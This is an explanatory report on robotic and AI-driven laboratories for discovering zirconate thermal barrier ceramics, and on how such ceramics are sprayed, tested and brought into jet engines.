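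The university describes its control software only as purpose-built. AlabOS, the A-Lab's well-documented software, shows what such a program has to do. It had handled about 3,500 samples over a year and a half when Fei and colleagues described it.

AlabOS represents the laboratory as a set of positions, each with room for one sample. When an arm moves a crucible, the software updates the sample's position in a database. Each sample keeps its own identity number, so its record carries over when a robot tips the material into a new container. This tracking would matter at Nottingham because most rare-earth zirconates are white or pale powders. If two samples were swapped, nobody would notice by looking, and the model would learn the wrong conductivity for both recipes.

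AlabOS represents an experiment as a chart of tasks, with arrows showing which ones must finish before others can start. Before a task begins, it has to reserve the devices and positions it needs. Reservations prevent two tasks from using the same arm at the same time, but they can also cause a deadlock. If one task has reserved the furnace and is waiting for the arm, while another has reserved the arm and is waiting for the furnace, neither can continue. The usual remedy is to make every task reserve devices in the same order. Fei and colleagues' example heating task reserves the furnace and then the arm.

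Two arms in a shared space can also collide. A simple precaution is to treat the shared area as another device that only one arm can reserve at a time. The A-Lab's layout largely avoids the problem. In the work by Rendy and colleagues, one arm leaves dried samples at a transfer station, and a second arm, on a rail, collects them for the furnaces.

The software must also send each instrument commands in a form it accepts. In AlabOS, a short program for each device translates general instructions, such as to open a furnace door, into that device's protocol. A simulation mode lets programmers test these instructions without moving hardware.

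AlabOS assigns equipment as it becomes free instead of following a fixed timetable, which would require accurate estimates of how long each task takes. This approach suits furnaces because their cooling time can vary with the load.

### Stopping safely and recovering

When a task fails, AlabOS cancels the tasks that depend on it, while unrelated samples can continue. It can also prompt a person to free a stuck arm or replace supplies, then wait for them to confirm the problem is solved. The software automatically releases the failed task's reservations so that a crashed program cannot block a furnace indefinitely. This changes only the database, so an arm listed as free may still be holding a crucible and should check its gripper before the next job.

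The safest way to stop depends on the device. An arm can usually stop where it is. Switching off a furnace at 1,600 °C may cool a zirconate faster than planned and leave it with the wrong crystal structure. If the arm develops a fault, it would be better to keep the furnace door closed and let the heating programme finish.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Building Labs* that some devices failed without reporting an error, so the software could not distinguish success from failure. An independent check, such as a camera or a balance, can catch some of these failures.

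Some faults that the software detects may still need a person to fix them, but that person doesn't have to be in the room. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from Nottingham's School of Computer Science, describes a test of remote repair at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Six people with little experience of remote control steered a robot arm using a camera on its wrist and a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction. They dealt with three simulated faults: an interrupted vial transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial.

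The operators made 86 attempts, half with the knob controlling every movement and half with two of the rotations assigned to separate keys. They succeeded in 70.5 per cent of attempts with the knob alone and 80.4 per cent with the keys. The difference is about four attempts out of 43, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence on speed is stronger. In successful attempts, the operators were on average 25.6 seconds faster with the keys (95 per cent confidence interval about 14 to 37 seconds).

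In a second experiment, eight operators had to steer the arm around obstacles and line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half succeeded on each of the first two tries, but everyone did by the sixth. Their average time fell from 77 seconds to 39 after they saw demonstrations of a route with several intermediate stops. Practice may explain much of this improvement, because the guided attempts always came last.

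At the A-Lab's error rate, about 8 per cent of batches that needed two heatings would need a person to step in. If remote operators could fix four in five of these faults, fewer than 2 per cent of these batches would need someone in the room. The second figure is optimistic, because a gripper cannot repair a worn heater and none of the faults in the experiment involved a hot crucible.

### Where Nottingham stands on a scale of autonomy

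Several scales describe how autonomous a laboratory is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses one with six levels, which distinguishes a connected workflow from a closed loop. King's earlier robots, Adam and Eve, were among the first to choose and run their own biology experiments.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Carries out calculations or searches on request | Set the question, design the experiments and draw the conclusions |
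| 1: Task | Performs one limited task, such as analysing data or optimising a given function | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow | Combines several tasks and may propose experiments | Control the research and repeatedly select, approve or transfer information |
| 3: Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model | Set the goal, the permitted actions and the limits |
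| 4: Research programme | Develops its own smaller questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review |
| 5: Open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

The Nottingham system fits level 2 best. It combines several physical tasks, and the group has software that proposes recipes, but people have to measure the samples and interpret the results. Level 3 would require the system to analyse its own results and use them to choose the next experiment.

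The laboratory could be rated level 1, because the robots followed a set sequence and preparing a sample is arguably one limited task. The recipe software alone is also at level 1, because it optimises a function that people gave it. Level 2 is fair only if the robots and the recipe software count as one system, and the release does not show them working together.

King recommends reporting a system's level of autonomy separately from its reliability and the importance of its results, since a level 3 system could make an important discovery while a level 5 system produced trivial work. Level numbers also differ between scales. Wu and colleagues use a five-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars and place the A-Lab at level 4, but its work fits level 3 on King's scale.

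King reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for systems in which choosing and interpreting experiments are part of a closed feedback loop. The October demonstration does not meet that definition. The argument for using the name is that active learning suggests recipes. In the release carried by AZoRobotics, Hussain mentions opportunities for "further integration with intelligent experimental planning", but this does not settle whether the name fits, because "further" could mean that some integration already exists. However, Attwood reports that the researchers see the platform as a foundation for more autonomous research, so the name describes the group's goal better than what it has demonstrated.

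### A closed loop that includes a furnace

The A-Lab's search for battery materials is a closer comparison for Nottingham than the Toronto alloy search that Gaulin describes. The Toronto search was a closed loop, but it used a laser to print samples, whereas the A-Lab's robots fired ceramic powders in furnaces. In the A-Lab search, Rendy and colleagues were looking for NASICONs, crystals that sodium ions can move through easily and that could replace the liquid in a sodium battery. Like the Nottingham zirconates, these crystals can hold a mixture of metals, but some mixtures separate into unwanted phases.

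Their software gives each possible recipe a cost and looks for the lowest:

cost = 50 × (P_stability + P_size + P_conductivity + P_lattice) + P_impurity

Each P is a penalty. The penalties for instability, for metals of very different sizes and for poor expected conductivity are based on earlier data, including 484 published measurements for conductivity. The lattice and impurity penalties are based on XRD scans of samples the robots have already made. These two penalties steer the next recipe towards the dimensions of the NASICON crystal that formed and away from elements found in unwanted phases.

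In one trial, a recipe with equal parts hafnium, zirconium and germanium produced a sample that was only about 53 per cent NASICON by weight. Both germanium and zirconium appeared in the unwanted phases. The software cut germanium's share of the three metals from a third to about 6 per cent but raised zirconium's, because the dimensions of the NASICON crystal suggested a mixture rich in hafnium and zirconium. The next sample was a single phase.

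The main campaign covered 54 combinations of elements in 78 trials. In the first round, 24 of 62 recipes produced some NASICON, and it was the main phase in 12. The software then redesigned 16 of those 24 recipes. Across both rounds, NASICON was the main phase in 23 samples, so 11 of them must have come from the second round.

The share of samples that were mainly NASICON rose from 19 per cent to 69 per cent, but this overstates the effect of feedback. All 16 redesigned recipes came from the 24 that had already produced some NASICON, and half of those 24 were already mainly NASICON. The improvement from feedback was probably closer to a rise from a half to two-thirds. Three of the 16 became less pure, and two failed to form a NASICON close to the intended composition.

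Eighteen of the 23 successful recipes were in or near the range where the software expected high ionic conductivity. People pressed and sintered only six samples by hand and measured their conductivity. Of the three in or near the range, two reached 0.7 and 0.3 millisiemens per centimetre, but the third reached only 0.01. The three farther away were all between 0.01 and 0.06. This suggests the target range was useful, but six samples are too few to show how reliable it is.

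The automated loop therefore covered making the right crystal, but not testing how well it conducted heat. The researchers also intervened between rounds by leaving out recipes with scandium, which is expensive, and by choosing recipes in a multiple of eight to fill the furnaces.

Nottingham could start with a similar loop. The robots would make a powder, scan it and pass the result to software that adjusts the recipe until only pyrochlore forms. To measure thermal conductivity, people would need to press pellets only from the successful recipes.

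The main risk is that such a search would favour pure samples over good insulators. In one A-Lab series, the purity score rose from 0.53 to 0.81 while the recipe moved well outside the range for high ionic conductivity. A similar problem could arise with zirconates, because mixing rare earths of very different sizes tends to lower thermal conductivity but also makes a second phase more likely. The software would need to score samples on predicted thermal conductivity as well as purity.

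### Software that adds missing steps

Even this simpler loop would require the Nottingham team to connect an XRD instrument and program a robot to load it, which usually takes specialists a long time. Bai and colleagues, mainly at the Universities of Toronto and Amsterdam, have built a "self-building laboratory" in which AI agents do much of this kind of work. Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agents build a simulated copy of the laboratory, identify skills the robots lack and develop them in simulation and on real equipment.

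In one experiment, the system made quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow. After a person approved the plan, the system sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot to fill a plate that has 96 small wells. In another 19 stages, a robot arm moved the plate, had it sealed, changed its grip and loaded it into an optical reader, which monitored the wells for eight hours.

The agents took about 90 minutes to build a simulated copy of a different platform and model its 28 fluid channels. In 12 tests of 5 to 10 minutes each, the model predicted to within 1.4 seconds when the middle of a section of liquid would pass a sensor. The system also designed a missing vial holder, printed it and had a robot install it.

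The agents reasoned too slowly to control the chemistry directly. Once they found a working sequence, they saved it as an ordinary program that could run without the AI model unless something unexpected happened. People still had to settle disagreements between agents and help work out how far to lower a needle into a vial.

None of these experiments used a furnace, and the demonstrations with several workstations took place only in simulation. But the agents taught a robot to load an instrument designed for people, which required sub-millimetre accuracy and a sense of touch. Loading a pellet into a measuring instrument would be a similar problem. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time their system saves.

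### How to measure a better search

A good search can need fewer experiments to reach a target, or find a better result in the same number. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, review two standard measures of these gains:

- **Acceleration factor:** the number of experiments a reference search needs to reach a chosen target, divided by the number active learning needs
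- **Enhancement factor:** the best result from active learning divided by the best result from the reference search, after the same number of experiments

For thermal conductivity, where lower is better, the second ratio has to be turned upside down so that a value above 1 still means an improvement. The following table gives an invented example in W/mK:

| Samples made | Best with active learning | Best with random choices | Enhancement factor |
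|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.70 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 1.17 |

If each search first reached 1.70 W/mK at the point shown, active learning needed 5 samples and random search needed 20, so the acceleration factor is 20 / 5 = 4. The enhancement factor rises at first, then falls as random search catches up.

In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They summarise this as six times faster than random sampling, but their list of 33 cases also includes other comparisons:

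| Compared with | Cases |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 19 |
| Evenly spaced or spread-out samples | 6 |
| Another algorithm | 6 |
| Human choices | 2 |

The median factor is 5 for the 19 comparisons with random choices alone. Only 7 of the 33 cases involved separate campaigns of new physical experiments. The others replayed existing data or used computer models. Both comparisons with people have a factor of 1.3, though one appears to compare people with a random search.

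People can also do better than an algorithm at the start of a search. In one of the reviewed studies, 50 expert chemists had yields 15 per cent higher than the algorithm's after five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. The Nottingham search stopped after four ceramics, which is earlier than the point where the algorithm in that study caught up.

Four is also far too few to expect much benefit from active learning. Adesiji and colleagues found that the enhancement factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments for each quantity the search can vary. The Nottingham search varies three, so it would need about 30 to 60 samples to reach that peak, or 15 to 30 rounds at two samples per round.

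The enhancement factor would probably be modest even then. The three zirconates in the original data had a median conductivity of 2.06 W/mK, and the rough lower limit for a dense zirconate is 1.3 W/mK. If those figures are typical, even a perfect search could not raise the factor above about 1.6 (2.06 / 1.3). The acceleration factor would be more informative if the group chose the target beforehand.

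The group could make a first estimate of the acceleration factor without firing any new pellets. It has conductivities for 42 ceramics: 21 from San Diego, 2 from the first round and 19 from its own earlier pellets. It could hide these values from the software, let it pick one ceramic at a time and count the picks until it finds the best. Random picking would take 21.5 picks on average, so finding the best in 7 would give an acceleration factor of about 3. The group would have to repeat the test from many starting points, because the software could find the best ceramic early by luck in a single run.

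### Fewer experiments or faster experiments

An acceleration factor counts experiments, so it does not change if a robot makes each sample twice as fast. The time for a whole search depends on both:

time = number of samples / samples made per week

With the Nottingham firing schedule, a person working office hours could heat the powder during the day, press it in the late afternoon and sinter it overnight. That would give about five batches a week. Robots working around the clock with the same two furnaces could manage about ten, because sintering alone takes 16.5 hours. Suppose that each batch contains one sample and that a random search needs 60 samples, while active learning needs 10:

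| How the laboratory works | Samples needed | Samples per week | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, random choices | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| People, active learning | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Robots, random choices | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots, active learning | 10 | 10 | 1 |

In this example, better choices make the search six times faster and the robots make it twice as fast, so together they make it twelve times faster. A person with good software would finish well before robots that chose at random.

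Active learning would save less time if the furnaces were full, because it has to wait for results between batches. With eight samples in each batch, the robots could fire all 60 random samples in eight batches, or less than a week. Active learning would still save materials, and it would save a lot of work as long as people have to press and measure every pellet by hand.

The university's release does not compare the software's choices with random or human ones, and it does not give the time a robot or a person takes to prepare a sample. The group could measure the gain in speed by timing the same batch prepared by robots and by a person, and counting the hours of human attention each method needs.

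## From a powder to a coating on an engine part

AZoRobotics describes the process up to the point where the robots retrieve a fired sample. Before the ceramic can protect an engine, someone has to turn it into a layer a few tenths of a millimetre thick, attach it to metal and show that it stays attached. Spraying changes the ceramic's pores, cracks and sometimes its crystal structure, so a material that performs well as a pellet can still make a poor coating.

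### The layers on a turbine blade

The blade's nickel alloy carries the load. The bond coat on top of it is a layer of aluminium-rich metal about a tenth of a millimetre thick. In *Multilayer GZ/YSZ thermal barrier coating from suspension and solution precursor thermal spray*, Leng, Rincon Romero and Hussain (2023) describe coatings made at Nottingham with a 102-micrometre (µm) bond coat of cobalt, nickel, chromium, aluminium and yttrium.

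The aluminium oxide that grows on the bond coat protects the metal underneath because oxygen moves through it very slowly. But as this oxide layer thickens, the stress in it rises. The ceramic top coat sits on this layer, so the layer can determine how long the whole coating lasts, even though it is only a few micrometres thick.

The top coat may have several layers. *Solution precursor thermal spraying of gadolinium zirconate for thermal barrier coating*, an earlier paper from the group by Leng, Rincon Romero and colleagues, notes that a single layer of gadolinium zirconate survives repeated heating less well than YSZ. The group therefore uses the YSZ underlayer described earlier.

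### How spraying builds the ceramic

In atmospheric plasma spraying, an electric arc turns a gas such as argon into a jet of plasma, and a feeder blows ceramic powder into it. The particles melt in flight, hit the part at a hundred metres a second or more, flatten into discs called splats and solidify. A robot arm sweeps the spray gun back and forth until the splats build up to the right thickness.

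The main alternative to plasma spraying is electron-beam vapour deposition, in which a beam evaporates the ceramic in a vacuum and the vapour condenses on the part in narrow columns. Engine makers generally use it for the rotating blades of aircraft engines. They use plasma spraying for combustors, many fixed parts and the large blades of power-station turbines.

Suspension spraying replaces the powder with a liquid containing much finer particles, about half a micrometre across in the Nottingham work. Dry particles that small would clump in a powder feeder. Solution-precursor spraying uses a solution of dissolved salts, and the ceramic forms in the flame as the water evaporates and the salts break down. Leng and colleagues used gadolinium nitrate and zirconium acetate, the same kinds of salt as in the group's later pellet recipe. A solution mixed by the robots could in principle go straight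 to a spray gun, avoiding 22 hours in furnaces. The group's earlier "material discovery apparatus" was based on this idea.

Spraying a solution is slow, however. In the Nottingham work, 50 passes of the gun built 30 µm of gadolinium zirconate from solution, compared with 135 µm or more from suspension. The gun also had to stay within 85 mm of the sample, which makes complicated shapes hard to coat. Leng and colleagues say that high investment costs, a limited supply of the liquids and immature technology have held back industrial use of both liquid methods.

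### Pores, cracks and crystal structure

*Multilayer GZ/YSZ Thermal Barrier Coating from Suspension and Solution Precursor Plasma Spray* (2023), a companion study from the group, gives a thermal conductivity of 0.9 W/mK for coatings made by plasma spraying and 1.5 W/mK for those made by vapour deposition. Dense YSZ has a conductivity of about 2.3 W/mK. With the heat flow and thickness used earlier, these values give temperature drops of 222, 133 and 87 °C. The best first-round ceramic from the Nottingham search, as a dense layer, gave a drop of only 105 °C. The deposition method can therefore matter more than the composition.

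The shape of the pores explains much of this. A porosity of 15 per cent would lower the conductivity of YSZ by only a fifth, to 1.84 W/mK, according to the formula the group used to correct its pellet measurements. But that formula suits roughly round pores. Many of the gaps in a plasma-sprayed coating are flat and lie between splats, across the path of the heat. Gaps between columns run along that path and block less heat, but they let the ceramic stretch with the metal.

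Some coatings combine strain tolerance with low thermal conductivity. The U.S. Department of Energy's *ultra high temperature thermal barrier coating development and validation* describes a solution-sprayed coating of yttrium aluminium garnet. Vertical cracks let it tolerate strain, and boundaries between spray passes lower its conductivity.

Suspension and solution spraying can produce either columns or vertical cracks. Columns form because very small droplets follow the gas as it turns sideways near the surface. They strike the sides of any bumps, which grow and shield the hollows between them from later droplets. Vertical cracks form because each splat shrinks as it freezes while the layer beneath holds it in place. The tension builds with each pass until the ceramic splits. In one of the Nottingham coatings, this happened once the YSZ was about 40 µm thick.

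Fast freezing also affects the crystal structure. Leng and colleagues detected a little pyrochlore in their gadolinium zirconate powder, but only fluorite in the sprayed coating. They estimate that the splats cooled at a million degrees a second or faster. At that rate, a splat cools from 1,550 to 1,200 °C in about a third of a millisecond, which is too fast for its atoms to become ordered. One of the group's pellets takes more than an hour to cool through the same range.

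This is a problem for a search based on pellets, because the Nottingham software looks for pyrochlores, but the same recipe could become fluorite when sprayed, with a different conductivity and expansion. Lanthanum-rich recipes might keep more of their order than gadolinium zirconate does, and long service at high temperature might restore some of the lost order. The group could test this by spraying one of its two single-phase ceramics and comparing the coating with the pellet.

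### Two coatings in a cycling furnace

Leng and colleagues compared a coating of two ceramic layers with one that had a third, denser layer on the outside. They wanted the dense layer to narrow the vertical cracks and keep out molten sand, while the cracks in the layers below kept those layers flexible. They sprayed both coatings using a high-velocity flame of hydrogen and oxygen instead of a plasma.

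| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| YSZ, next to the bond coat | 110 µm | 115 µm |
| Gadolinium zirconate from suspension | 165 µm | 135 µm |
| Dense gadolinium zirconate from solution | None | 30 µm |
| Vertical cracks per millimetre | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Furnace cycles before failure | 74 ± 13 | 55 ± 4 |
| Molten sand after 30 minutes | Reached full depth | Reached full depth |

In each furnace cycle, the samples heated to 1,135 °C in 10 minutes, stayed there for 45 minutes and cooled to below 100 °C in about 30 minutes. A camera took a picture every minute, and a sample counted as failed when more than a fifth of its coating had come off. The two-layer coating lasted about 105 hours and the three-layer coating about 78. The researchers tested only three samples of each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

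Both coatings came off where the ceramic met the aluminium oxide layer, which had grown to about 6 µm thick. Other groups had reported failure at 5 µm and at 7–8 µm with different bond coats. The bond coat's aluminium content had fallen from about 9 to 4.5 per cent by weight, leaving less aluminium to maintain the protective oxide.

Leng and colleagues think the two-layer coating may have lasted longer because it had more vertical cracks. If the metal expands by 0.1 per cent more than the ceramic, ten cracks per millimetre would each have to open by 0.1 µm to make up the difference. With 5.5 cracks per millimetre, each would have to open by 0.18 µm, and the ceramic between them would carry more stress. The other coating's extra layer may also have added stress.

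A furnace heats the metal and the ceramic to the same temperature, whereas cooling air in an engine keeps the metal cooler than the coating's surface. The test is therefore hard on the bond coat but fairly easy on the ceramic. It also stays below 1,200 °C, the temperature above which gadolinium zirconate should have an advantage over YSZ. A burner rig, which heats the front of a sample with a flame while air cools the back, comes closer to engine conditions. The study also did not aim to compare these coatings with a commercial one, so it does not show that either would outlast the YSZ it might replace.

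### Half an hour under molten sand

For the sand test, the researchers sprayed an artificial CMAS powder, mixed with water, onto fresh samples and let it dry. They added 15 milligrams per square centimetre, then heated the samples for half an hour at 1,250 °C, which is above the powder's melting point of about 1,220 °C.

This was a severe test because the dose produced about four times as much melt as the ceramic's pores could hold. At a typical density of 2.7 g/cm³, the melt would form a layer 56 µm deep. The ceramic was about 275 µm thick and 5 per cent porous, so its pores would hold only enough melt for a layer about 14 µm deep. Leng and colleagues describe the dose as an industry standard but note that the amount reaching a real part depends on the engine's airflow and the dust.

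The melt ran down the vertical cracks and reached the full depth of both coatings. Gadolinium zirconate reacted with it to form needles of apatite, a calcium gadolinium silicate, which sealed many of the cracks, but not soon enough to stop the melt. As the samples cooled, the top coats shattered and part of the gadolinium zirconate was lost.

A crack's width affects both how far the melt flows into it and how much apatite is needed to seal it. Leng and colleagues cite the Washburn equation, in which the depth a liquid reaches in a given time is proportional to the square root of the crack's width, so the melt should get half as far in a crack a quarter as wide. The researchers warn that narrow cracks pull the melt in more strongly, but these cracks also slow its flow, and the second effect is larger. Narrow cracks also take less apatite to seal. Earlier work cited in the study found that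 gadolinium zirconate could seal cracks narrower than 1 µm.

A dense outer layer may still be useful. In *Multilayer GZ/YSZ Thermal Barrier Coating from Suspension and Solution Precursor Plasma Spray*, the group made similar two- and three-layer designs, 335 and 398 µm thick, by plasma spraying, and the dense layer did limit how far the melt penetrated. Because the same ceramics gave different results, a laboratory cannot judge sand resistance from composition alone.

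### Machine learning for the spray gun

A standard commercial powder has more than 27 spraying parameters to optimise, according to *Active learning-driven uncertainty reduction for in-flight particle characteristics of atmospheric plasma spraying* (Memon, Gjerde and colleagues, 2023), the Nottingham study of silicon mentioned earlier. Silicon is a coating for ceramic composite parts, not a thermal barrier, but the equipment is similar.

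The researchers varied the argon pressure, the hydrogen pressure, the current and the distance from gun to target. A sensor measured the temperature and speed of the particles in flight. After 26 runs, the researchers used a Gaussian process to find the settings where its predictions were least certain. Five of the six runs selected this way were at distances of 50–68 mm, which the first 26 had barely covered.

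The average error fell by about half, as mentioned earlier, but the two predictions improved very unevenly:

| Prediction | Error after 26 runs | Error after 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Particle temperature | 46.4 °C | 41.4 °C |
| Particle speed | 18.2 m/s | 0.9 m/s |

Memon and colleagues say that a combined change of 50 °C and 20 m/s is enough to alter a coating, so the temperature predictions were only just accurate enough. The error in speed looks too small, given that the sensor is accurate to 2 per cent, or 4 m/s at 200 m/s. A constant bias in the sensor would not add to this error, but it is still surprising that six extra runs could make the model so precise.

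The study also set a target of 2,588 °C and 242 m/s, which it assumed to be optimal. The closest of the original runs had reached 2,639 °C and 220 m/s. After ten rounds of optimisation, the software found settings that it predicted would give 2,589 °C and 249 m/s. The study does not report the structure of the coatings, so it shows progress in predicting the spray but not in making a better coating.

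The later paper *A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) looks for settings that give a coating low porosity and a smooth surface while also keeping the particles cooler. For a high-velocity flame, it found two distinct groups of good settings, one with a low ratio of fuel to oxygen and a low coating velocity, and the other with a high ratio and a high velocity. An engineer who adjusted one setting at a time could easily miss one of the groups.

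*Leveraging Real-Time Data Analysis and Multiple Kernel Learning* (2025) is about spraying large plates at the steelmaker voestalpine. Its model predicted particle speed, particle temperature and coating porosity with errors 45 to 65 per cent smaller than those of a simple linear model. These coatings are for steelmaking equipment, so the model would need new data before anyone used it on a zirconate.

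The most relevant result comes from GE. In *Machine Learning to optimize durability of TBC columnar structure*, Vozar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) worked on thermal barrier coatings sprayed from suspension. They first spread their trials across the range of settings, then trained a model to predict which settings would produce columns. This doubled the share of trials that produced them. Several of the columnar coatings beat the target of a 40 per cent longer life when tested with one side hot and the other cool.

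The team then trained a second model on the durability results, and sprayed and tested coatings using the new settings it recommended. The conference abstract doesn't report how those coatings performed, so the gain in coating life is evidence for columnar coatings and for the model used to find them, but not yet for the second model, which predicts coating life.

By 2026 researchers were also trying to replace the specialised sensor with a camera. *Video-Based Prediction of In-Flight Particle Characteristics in Atmospheric Plasma Spraying* (2026) uses video to predict the particles' behaviour. It also describes ThermoAnoNet, an earlier system that monitors the part's temperature for signs of faults such as a clogged nozzle. A self-driving laboratory would need such a check, because a worn or clogged gun could make a good composition look bad.

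### Laboratories that deposit coatings automatically

By 2022, a laboratory in Vancouver had automated a spraying process and was using the results to choose the next experiments automatically. Rupnow, MacLeod and colleagues describe the system, called Ada, in *A Self-driving Laboratory Optimizes A Scalable Process For Making Functional Coatings*. A robot arm links its stations for mixing, spraying and measuring. Ada sprayed dissolved palladium salts onto hot glass, where they reacted to form a metal film.

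The researchers began with a recipe that had worked when they dripped the liquid onto glass. When they sprayed the liquid at 250 °C, it did not form a continuous film, probably because the droplets floated on a cushion of their own vapour, as can happen on a very hot surface. Ada therefore had to adjust the liquid and the spraying together, which involved seven variables.

The system ran 91 cycles without human intervention, testing almost every recipe twice. The first 15 recipes were random, and the best came after 63 cycles. It produced a film with an electrical conductivity of 4.08 million siemens per metre, twice the previous best for this method. The recipe contained 30 per cent of a solvent with a high boiling point, which helped the droplets wet the glass. It also worked unchanged on an area eight times larger.

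Ada handled up to four samples at a time, so its software had to choose new recipes before the latest results were available. An ordinary optimiser would keep selecting the same recipe. Rupnow and colleagues made theirs rotate through four rules. Three gave different weights to uncertainty, and the fourth picked the recipe farthest from any earlier trial. Nottingham could use a similar rotation to choose the recipes for a furnace tray.

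More recent systems can adjust to each sample. The Chicago laboratory evaporates silver in a vacuum to make films with chosen optical properties. According to *A self-driving physical vapor deposition system making sample-specific decisions on the fly* (2025), it first deposits a thin calibration layer, which lets the model account for that sample's conditions. A spraying laboratory could similarly fire a short burst past the sensor before coating the part.

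Neither system shows that a robot could develop a thermal barrier coating. Ada's films were 10 to 100 nanometres thick, so the ceramic on the Nottingham samples was at least 2,700 times thicker. Thickness matters because the energy available to peel a layer off is roughly

G = σ² × h / 2E

where σ is the stress in the layer, h its thickness and E its stiffness. At the same stress and stiffness, a layer 2,700 times thicker has 2,700 times as much energy to drive a crack along its base. The vertical cracks in the Nottingham coating appeared only after 40 µm, a thickness that Ada's films never came near. Metals can also relieve stress by deforming, while ceramics tend to crack.

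Testing is also slower. Ada could run up to 100 experiments a day because its instruments measured a film's thickness and conductivity within minutes. With a furnace-cycling test that lasts 105 hours, 91 cycles would take about 13 months. Testing samples in batches would shorten this, but each choice would then be based on fewer results.

### The route into an engine

A coating that passes laboratory tests still has to work on real parts. *Demonstration of Coating Techniques for Reduced Engine Maintenance Costs* (2022), from the American manufacturing research consortium NCMS, describes how GE prepared sand-resistant coatings for a test in a T408 military engine. The main coating was a treated version of one GE already used, so it was an easier case than a new ceramic would be.

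The engineers practised on scrap blades and nozzles until the thickness and coverage met their requirements. They made new drawings for the coated parts, including checks that the coating had not affected the cooling passages. Then they coated nine blades with the treated coating, eight blades with particles that react with sand, and seven nozzles with those particles and machined slots. Some parts failed inspection, and the engineers rejected them or sent them back.

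The team built the engine with new and standard coatings side by side so that both would face the same conditions. The team placed standard nozzles near the hottest regions. The engine passed its acceptance test with no early coating failures, and the team then shipped it to the US Navy for a longer test with sand and salt water.

NCMS rates the coatings at technology readiness level 6 out of 9, which means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. But the longer test had not yet taken place when the report was published, and the acceptance run alone is weak evidence of resistance to sand. In a later brief, NCMS (2025) still calls CMAS a substantial and ongoing threat to aircraft engines.

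Long tests are hard to avoid because nobody can yet predict a coating's life reliably. The University of Manchester's *Helping Rolls-Royce plc improve jet engine efficiency* explains that engineers needed to know how new coatings would perform over the long term before putting them in an engine, but standard laboratory tests could not predict this. Researchers at IMDEA Materials (2026), a Spanish institute, have built a model that predicts coating life from the underlying physics, but they have not finished checking it against experiments.

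Thermal Processing (2024), a trade magazine, estimates that a coating technology can take five to ten years to go from inception to production, so a ceramic discovered in late 2026 would reach production between 2031 and 2036. Most candidates never do. Two of the most widely used materials, YSZ and gadolinium zirconate, date from the 1980s and the early 2000s, according to Kaufmann, Sharobem and colleagues (2025) in *Data-Driven Design and Rapid Evaluation of Novel Thermal Barrier Coatings*. Researchers have evaluated many others since, but few have reached the market. Kaufmann and colleagues work for the coatings supplier Oerlikon Metco, which is also using AI, thermodynamic models and rapid experiments to look for new compositions.
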